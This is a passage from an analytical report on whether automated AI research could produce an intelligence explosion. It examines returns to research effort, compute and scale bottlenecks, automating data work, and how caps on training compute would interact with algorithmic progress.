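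Suppose AI systems do all the research, and doubling efficiency lets a company run twice as many of them on the same chips. To double efficiency again, total research effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), where r is the number of times efficiency doubles when total effort doubles. The workforce now produces effort twice as fast, so each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. With r = 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer than the last, so progress slows. With r = 1.2 each takes 11% less time, and with r = 1.9 each takes 28% less, so progress accelerates.

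These last two values are the ends of the range that Ho and Whitfill estimated for three areas of AI research, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

Several analyses that find such an explosion plausible share the same evidence, so their agreement adds little support. Davidson and Houlden say in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* that both their model and an earlier one by Eth and Davidson draw heavily on a single set of 2024 estimates.

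#### Why a higher rate raises the estimate

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the returns to research effort by dividing the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency by that of effort. For efficiency, they use Ho and colleagues' estimate of 3× a year. They also use 3× a year for effort, because AI companies' staff and the chips available for experiments have both grown at about that rate. This gives ln 3 / ln 3, or 1.

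Cunningham and colleagues then ask how much AI systems must contribute for progress to accelerate without any growth in staff or compute. With returns of 1 and the relationship between compute and the Epoch Capabilities Index described above, each additional point on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about 4× as productive, and the index had risen 16 points since the company's first coding agent. That is about 9% per point, short of the required 15%, even though 4× is very likely an overestimate. They conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating itself, although the contribution per point is probably growing.

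This conclusion depends on the disputed rate. Repeating the calculation with other published rates, and leaving everything else unchanged, gives very different thresholds.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Source of the rate | Estimated returns | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | Gundlach and colleagues, small scale | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5× | Gundlach and colleagues, frontier scale | 0.83 | 18% |
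| 3× | Ho and colleagues | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10× | Ho's 2026 guess | 2.1 | 7% |

At Ho's rate of 10× a year, the same 9% would already be above the threshold, so a higher measured rate makes an explosion look more likely. Ho thinks replacing 3× with 10× should raise published estimates of the returns several-fold.

The last row probably exaggerates the returns, though, since efficiency may have improved faster recently just because companies put more into research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort has also been growing 10× a year, the estimated returns fall back to 1. Cunningham and colleagues kept 3× for effort growth partly because their efficiency figure comes from an earlier period and they do not know how much companies spend on each kind of research input.

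#### Why dependence on compute lowers it

The calculation attributes all of the gain in efficiency to research effort. If part of the gain came from training the same architecture with more compute, the true returns to research effort are lower. Ho says that, to his knowledge, no model of a software intelligence explosion counts growth in training compute as a source of software progress. Some include the compute used for experiments, but that is a different bottleneck.

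The first two rows of the table give a rough idea of the correction. A software-only explosion would happen without larger training runs, so the rate at a fixed scale is more relevant than the rate at the frontier. Even 1.5× a year may be too high, since most of the gain at a fixed scale came from the one-time switch to the Transformer.

Both corrections are large, and Ho thinks the net effect is unclear. He thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before studying the question, but he does not think the bottlenecks rule it out. He gives roughly a 15% chance to an extreme version in which software improves by five orders of magnitude in a year. To get around the bottleneck, AI researchers would need to find a new method with a very large advantage at current scale, or many methods with smaller advantages. Ho thinks this would be hard, since people have not already managed it, although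 a vast number of very capable AI researchers might.

#### Compute for experiments

A company also needs compute to test new ideas. Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), show that the possibility of an explosion depends on how easily research labour can replace this compute, which they measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, labour can replace compute fairly easily, and an explosion is possible when the returns to research are high enough.

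If σ is below 1, a shortage of compute holds back research however many AI researchers there are. An explosion could then happen only if each discovery made later ones so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers could also have caused an explosion. This seems very unlikely, since other technologies have needed growing numbers of researchers to keep improving. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from company data, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive.

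Whether software progress alone could cause an intelligence explosion may depend on whether small experiments can show what works in large runs. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". If so, experiments need more compute as frontier runs grow. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* says the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion in that case. It adds that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs, and that automated researchers might discover better ways to extrapolate.

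### Whether research would adapt to fixed compute

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues use two formulas to show how much depends on scale. The usual one is C = A × T, where C is capability, A is algorithm quality and T is training compute. The alternative, an extreme case of scale dependence, is C = min(A, T) × T, where better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them.

Suppose A and T are both 100, so capability is 10,000 under either formula. If AI researchers then improve the algorithms tenfold and compute stays at 100, capability rises to 100,000 under the usual formula but remains at 10,000 under the alternative. If compute also rises tenfold, both formulas give a million. Under the alternative formula, automated research could produce much better algorithms without raising capability until developers built larger clusters.

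The appendix says Gundlach and colleagues have shown "conclusively" that progress was biased towards large scales. Their experiments don't support so strong a claim, because they trained only small models and extrapolated to larger ones. But the appendix also makes an important objection to using this history to forecast progress under fixed compute. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because compute was growing, and they had little reason to look for methods that make the best use of a fixed budget. If compute stopped growing, or if a company told its AI systems to improve themselves on the chips they had, research might turn to methods that work at the available scale.

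Economists call this directed technical change. Cunningham and colleagues note that academic labs, which have little compute, already do some research of this kind. Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun have also kept finding gains at a very small scale, although many adapted existing techniques. These examples make some progress at fixed compute likely, but they do not show that it could be as fast as 3× a year.

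Forethought argued in an August 2026 article that larger training runs also make new methods easier to discover. Researchers could miss a scale-dependent method in a small experiment, but it becomes obvious as compute grows. In the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, the Transformer's advantage was about 6× at 10¹⁵ FLOP but about 91× at the compute used to introduce it in 2017. Forethought suggests that if nobody had discovered the Transformer by 2026, even a very badly implemented one would now be perhaps 100 times better than an LSTM instead of 1,000 times, which would still be hard to overlook.

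In this picture, each increase in compute gives researchers a new pool of possible methods. If compute is fixed, no new pools become available, so progress should be slower than in the past. But the past is also a less reliable guide, because the pool available at a future scale could contain more or better methods than any earlier one. An intelligence explosion that began when developers could train with 10³² FLOP might produce algorithms that are out of reach at 10²⁷. Forethought therefore thinks scale dependence could raise or lower the estimated chance of an explosion, depending on when it starts.

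The argument that there are more algorithmic improvements to find at larger scale rests mostly on analogy. Forethought points out that there is probably more to gain from organising 10,000 people well than from organising ten. There is better support for the argument that compute makes good methods easier to see, at least for methods that resemble the Transformer. However, researchers can waste large runs by following a bad rule, as they did during the two years of Kaplan scaling.

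### Automating work on data

If progress comes mostly from data, the bottleneck might be easier to overcome. Patel and Han report researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements to training corpora are the kind automated researchers could make by trial and error. A system could filter the same web pages in many ways, train a small model on each version and keep the version whose model scores best. Progress in data might speed up a lot once AI systems can do this research.

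However, filters that work in small runs may not help in large ones, where Mohri and colleagues found that raw text gradually catches up. Cunningham and colleagues also think filtering gives only a one-time boost. They expect post-training data to be easier to keep producing, because developers are only beginning to learn how to build good reinforcement learning tasks and AI systems could help design them. Ho thinks better tasks alone might sustain an explosion, although the gains from data might also depend on compute.

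Such progress would probably be uneven. In AI research, a system can change the training code, observe the result within minutes or hours and use it as new training data. In biology, useful feedback may require a slow and expensive laboratory experiment. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising code, from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. AI systems could rapidly improve the measured efficiency of training while improving much more slowly at tasks whose results are hard to check. A forecaster who treats algorithmic efficiency as a measure of general capability would miss this difference.

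### Caps on training compute

Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The agreement's sponsors assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, so the cap alone would gradually become less effective. They therefore also propose restricting research into better algorithms, which they admit would be "controversial and normally a bad idea".

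The largest pre-training runs use about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 times the proposed cap. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, a developer could match those runs within the cap in a little under six years. At 10× a year it would take less than three years, and at 1.5× about fifteen. If all further gains depended on scale, a developer could never match them, because the cap would also stop the gains. Forethought concludes that a firm cap would constrain developers for longer than its proponents expect, and that restrictions on research would be less necessary.

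By contrast, scale dependence would make it harder to slow research under plans that let training runs grow. *AI 2040*, one such plan, would increase the largest runs from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035. If a method's advantage grew as fast as the Transformer's did in the fitted lines, that advantage would increase more than 200-fold over that range. A ban on looking for such a method would be hard to sustain when even a crude version was obviously better.

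A firm cap could still fail in several ways. Developers would have a strong incentive to look for methods that perform well under it, which is the directed technical change that Cunningham and colleagues describe. They could also distil existing larger models, and distillation is partly why estimates of catch-up progress are so high. A cap on pre-training alone would also allow much more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning when a model answers.

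The effect of a cap also depends on the capability it is meant to prevent. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a frontier developer that keeps spending more on compute with a developer on a fixed budget. Both benefit from cheaper chips and better algorithms. On any measure with a maximum, such as the share of games won against human chess champions, the gap between them eventually disappears. A cheap phone can now beat any human player, so more compute makes no difference. On measures without a maximum, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete, the frontier developer can keep its lead indefinitely.

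Restrictions on compute would then only delay a danger that appears once a model passes a fixed level, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. According to Fogelson and colleagues, scale-dependent progress does not change this, because it has the same effect as faster growth in the frontier developer's compute. The developer with less compute takes longer to catch up but still does.

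Their result assumes that the restricted developer's effective compute keeps growing. This is reasonable for limits on chip exports, since a developer with a fixed budget can still buy better chips and adopt better methods. It is less certain for a cap measured in FLOP, because cheaper chips would not permit a larger run and only better algorithms and data could raise effective compute. If those gains also depended on larger runs, effective compute would stop growing and the delay could last as long as the cap did. If some gains were possible without larger runs, even growth of 1.5× a year would eventually reach a fixed level of danger.
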